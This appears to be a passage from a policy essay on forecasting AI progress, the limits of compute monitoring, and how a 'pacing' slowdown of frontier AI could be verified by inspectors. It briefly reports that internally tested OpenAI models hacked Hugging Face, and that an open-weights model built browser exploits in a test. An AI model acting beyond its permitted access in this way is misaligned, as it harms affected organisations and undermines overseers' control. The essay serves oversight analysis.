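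Alternatively, efficiency growth could have jumped, from twofold to 15-fold a year on the low estimate or from sixfold to nearly 120-fold on the high one. It is hard to say whether that would be a change in an input or in its effect, because efficiency estimates include any progress that compute doesn't explain. A stronger effect of compute would therefore also look like faster algorithmic progress. In either case, someone who watched only chips and training runs would have had no warning.

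Todd's explanation of his own errors also points to the link. In March 2025 he argued that pre-training, reinforcement learning, longer thinking and agent software would all keep improving models through 2028, and so far they have. But he didn't know whether the faster trend after 2024 would last, so he often forecast a rate halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how test scores reflect steady progress. Going from 2% to 4% on a test can take as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, so scores that start low can climb suddenly.

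This evidence has limits. Todd made only a handful of formal forecasts, three of which fell within his stated ranges. Most of the other people he assessed gave an overall judgement rather than projecting inputs, so the method isn't directly tested by their errors, though those errors do show that good information about chips wouldn't have been enough.

Forecasters still use inputs to predict progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo think that growth in training compute and in the number of researchers will slow, which would slow progress unless AI systems take over enough of the research to compensate.

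A correct forecast of the index could also mislead people about models' practical abilities. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work, and none of them met the standard it expects of its employees, not even the two at the top of the index.

### Progress that outsiders can't see

Someone who monitors inputs could miss efficient training runs, models that companies keep to themselves, and improvements that AI systems find.

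McCandlish's disclosure about Anthropic's training compute has shown that models can advance the frontier from below a legal threshold. Openly available models can also have dangerous skills. Bogaart and colleagues report a controlled test in which GLM 5.3, whose weights anyone can download, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It did this by studying security patches that had not yet reached users. Epoch discovered this ability by testing the model, and counting the operations in its training would not have revealed it. Such abilities are also getting cheaper. Stewart (2026), in the October issue of *The Epoch Brief*, cites an Epoch report that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices did for any earlier transformative technology.

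Unreleased models are harder to study because outsiders can't test them. In July 2025, OpenAI announced that an unreleased experimental model had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. A year later, models that OpenAI was still testing internally hacked Hugging Face. These cases show that companies have had stronger models than the public could use, but not how large the gap usually is.

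The delay between a model's internal use and its release matters because progress is fast. At 14 points a year, a company that used a model internally for three months before release would be 3.5 points ahead of its public scores. Six months would put it 7 points ahead, about as far as Fable 5.2 was above the trend. A sudden jump in public scores could therefore mean that progress had accelerated, or only that a company had released a model sooner after training it.

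A few months is also about the gap between competitors. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that leading US companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Public scores therefore can't reliably show which company is ahead.

Independent testing doesn't close this gap, because much of it also covers released models. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present METR's evidence on how well public models can do AI research. They conclude that these abilities are growing quickly and becoming harder to measure.

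AI systems that improve their successors could widen the gap further. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about that summer, mainly because AI was getting better at building the next generation. He can see internal results that outsiders can't, so his claim is worth taking seriously but hard to check. Fable 5.2's above-trend score and the recent gains on TasteVal are consistent with his account but don't prove it.

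Forecasters had considered such an acceleration unlikely. In a pilot study described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, AI forecasting experts gave a median probability of 20% that AI would soon make six years' worth of progress in two. Superforecasters gave 8%, or 18% if AI outperformed people on month-long research projects. Given how superforecasters did in Todd's comparison, their lower figure is not very reassuring.

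The effect on an input-based forecast could be large. Suppose efficiency was growing sixfold a year and AI systems doubled the speed of research, so that each year brought two years' worth of gains. Efficiency would then grow 36-fold a year, and effective compute would grow 180-fold instead of 30-fold with the same number of chips. One possible sign of such a speedup is a company's spending on its own use of AI, and Stewart reports that OpenAI's internal spending on AI coding has risen sharply. But this spending shows how much the company uses AI, not what the AI has discovered.

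### How long compute monitoring can work

If algorithms need fewer chips each year, governments may eventually be unable to control dangerous training by watching large clusters. In *The Closing Window*, published in August 2026, Barnett asks what could cause this. Barnett works at MIRI, which favours an international halt, but the argument also applies to governments that only want the option of restraining AI later.

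It assumes a plan for restraint in which states would ban training runs above a compute threshold, move every large cluster of AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips from the factory, and let one another verify all this. People could go on using existing models. The plan works only if training an advanced model takes a large, monitored cluster and any model someone could train below the threshold is safe.

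Better algorithms undermine both conditions, and the hardware can also spread. Smuggling, sales to small buyers and government stockpiles could leave enough untracked chips for a large training run, even if most of the world's chips stayed in a few known places. Stewart mentions trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia alone. Distributed training would make scattered chips more useful.

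Oversight would have to change most sharply if someone trained a catastrophically dangerous model. Barnett includes models that could automate AI research, because they could produce more dangerous successors. A frontier model takes many thousands of chips to train but only a few to run. The largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive, and no one knows how to prove to a rival state that every copy has been deleted. Governments would then have to monitor how people use chips, including in small clusters, as well as how developers train models.

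Barnett lists 15 ways governments could lose the option of restraint. Five are almost impossible to reverse, including algorithmic progress and the release of a dangerous model. Another six, such as the spread of hardware, are difficult to reverse. The remaining four, including states refusing inspections, are reversible.

Barnett doesn't estimate how long the window will stay open, because nobody knows which models would be dangerous or how many untracked chips would be too many. To illustrate what the answer depends on, suppose that training a dangerous model would take 100,000 of today's chips, and that a developer always trains for the same length of time. The table shows how many years better algorithms would take to reduce that requirement to a cluster too small for governments to monitor.

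| Smallest cluster that governments monitor | Efficiency grows 3-fold a year | 6-fold a year | 60-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7,000 chips (about 10 MW) | 2.4 years | 1.5 years | 0.6 years |
| 1,000 chips | 4.2 years | 2.6 years | 1.1 years |
| 100 chips | 6.3 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |

Newer chips would shorten these periods. If the untracked chips were twice as fast, every figure in the 3-fold column would fall by nearly eight months. Monitoring smaller clusters would lengthen the window, but inspectors would have far more sites to check.

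Barnett's other suggestions would also provide more time. Governments could require that new chips work only if they report their location, and encourage small customers to rent computing power instead of buying chips. Export controls on chipmaking equipment could keep production in a few factories. Barnett also thinks that a restraint lasting more than a few months would need some limits on research, since better algorithms would otherwise keep making the threshold less effective. Such limits would be hard to verify, but fairly few people can advance the frontier today, and a government that recruited many of them for a secret project might attract attention.

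The main counterargument is that frontier research still needs a great deal of compute. Anthropic says it trains its models more efficiently than outsiders assume, but it is increasing its compute spending about fourfold a year. It would have little reason to do so if good ideas could replace chips. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that most of AI companies' compute spending goes to research and development. If a model becomes dangerous only with very long reasoning, using it that way may also require a large cluster.

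This is a good reason to expect the leading developers to remain visible, but a weaker reason to expect the same of developers who catch up later with better algorithms and faster chips. Monitoring large clusters could therefore still reveal which developers are at the frontier long after it has stopped preventing others from reaching today's level of capability.

### What a slowdown would have to measure

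Amodei's September essay proposed "pacing the frontier", meaning developing AI slowly enough for safety work and outside checks to keep up, without stopping development. The plan had three steps: embedded evaluators at every frontier company, coordination among companies and governments in democratic countries, and then coordination with authoritarian governments. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time well.

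One supporter of pacing, quoted in thezvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, had "no idea" how to measure a speed limit. Another, Dean Ball, wanted a temporary slowdown to a rate still much faster than today's, so supporters can disagree about whether progress should be slower than it is now.

In late November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) was more specific, proposing a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. Anthropic would try a 14-day version. Amodei also said the company had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment.

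The AI Futures Project estimated the effects with its own model of AI progress. The figures, from Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, are medians of very wide ranges. They assume a company would observe the waiting periods for every improved model, not only major new ones.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all office work | What an inspector would have to check |
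|---|---|---|---|
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | When training ended, how capable the model is, and which model each research job used |
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | The same |
| Six-week delay to one pre-training run | 2 to 3 days for dangerous capabilities in general | Not given separately | When the run started and when the company had planned to start it |

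The pre-training delay is the easiest of these to see from outside, because a large run needs a large cluster. But it has the smallest estimated effect, since researchers can keep experimenting while they wait. Lifland thinks the model somewhat underestimates the delay, but even a delay several times as long would be only a week or two. An outsider who confirmed that the chips were not pre-training would still not know whether progress had slowed. The original start date also exists only in the company's plans.

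A waiting period would do more but depends almost entirely on internal records. A developer that keeps training a model has no obvious end date from which to count the days. Someone must also decide whether the model is significantly more capable, and a general index can measure that only roughly. The 90% interval for o1-mini runs from 133 to 138, a range equal to about four months of progress. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) introduces a method that improves the uncertainty estimates and compares models directly, which should help. The inspector would also have to know which model did the work in each research job, and only the company's logs could show that.

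Critics think the proposed waits are far too short. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, assumes that six more generations of Claude could lead to extremely capable AI, so a 14-day wait for each would total 84 days. Lifland welcomes the waiting periods but believes that making the risk very small would take years of slowdown, and therefore an agreement with China. He estimates that even the 60- to 90-day version would provide much less than the extra year or two Amodei hopes for.

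Lifland would rather cap the compute that companies use for AI research, which would also limit the experiments that continue during a pre-training delay. But a cap would depend on the same disputed classification of computing jobs that Dean and Larsen's compute disclosures depend on.

All these measures need someone inside the company, and Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step in making pacing commitments verifiable. According to Scientific American, Anthropic had earlier accepted that any pause would need a credible way to show that the leading developers had slowed down. The evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI might provide that evidence about their host companies. But a company that pauses also needs to know what its competitors are doing, including those in China, where American companies and evaluators have no comparable access.
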